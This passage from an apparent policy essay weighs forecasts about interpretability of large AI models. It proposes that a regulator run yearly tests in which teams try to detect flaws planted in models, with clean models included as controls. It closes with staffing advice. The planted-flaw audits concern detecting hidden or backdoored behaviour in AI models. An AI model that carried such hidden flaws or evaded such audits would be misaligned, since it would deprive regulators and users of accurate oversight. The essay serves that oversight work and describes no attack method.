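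| Nobody will fully explain a large model | Write rules about conduct and measured risk, and never demand a full explanation | Explanations still fail on many new inputs | An explanation of a commercial model correctly predicts its behaviour on new inputs |
| A focused effort, with AI agents helping, brings large gains in one to two years | Review plans every few months and keep particular methods out of the rules | Methods that agents invent beat the best human ones on unfamiliar models | The agents' gains disappear on unfamiliar models |

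Some of these forecasts will be hard to tell apart. Nearly everyone expects large models to remain partly unexplained at the end of 2027, so that outcome would barely support Ball's view that they always will be. A success rate of 60% on planted flaws would fit both the first forecast and the third. Measuring that rate would also take a fairly large test. With 100 flawed models and a true rate of 60%, the measured rate would usually fall between 50% and 70%.

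A regulator could commission such a test itself. One team would get the weights and another could only question the models, but both would have the same time and computing power. The test should include clean models, so that a team can't score well by flagging every model, and several developers should supply the models. Repeating the test each year with new models would give the regulator better evidence than essays from companies that sell AI.

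The regulator can start building before it has the results. If the tools become reliable at the end of 2027 and a team takes two years to set up, a regulator that starts now will be ready one year after the tools are, and one that waits for proof will be ready two years after. If the tools are not reliable until 2032, a full team of interpretability specialists started now would be ready about three years too early. Secure computers and engineers who can run a model would still be useful in the meantime, because attacks and fine-tuning need them too. It makes sense to build that part now, hire a few interpretability specialists, and use the yearly test to decide whether to hire more.

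Those few specialists would be worth having even if the tools improve slowly, because developers will keep publishing internal evidence about their own models. Brittney Ball points out that Amodei has admitted, about Anthropic's long safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get employee-like access and can publish what they find. A regulator could learn a lot from these evaluators, but would need someone on its own staff to judge their work.
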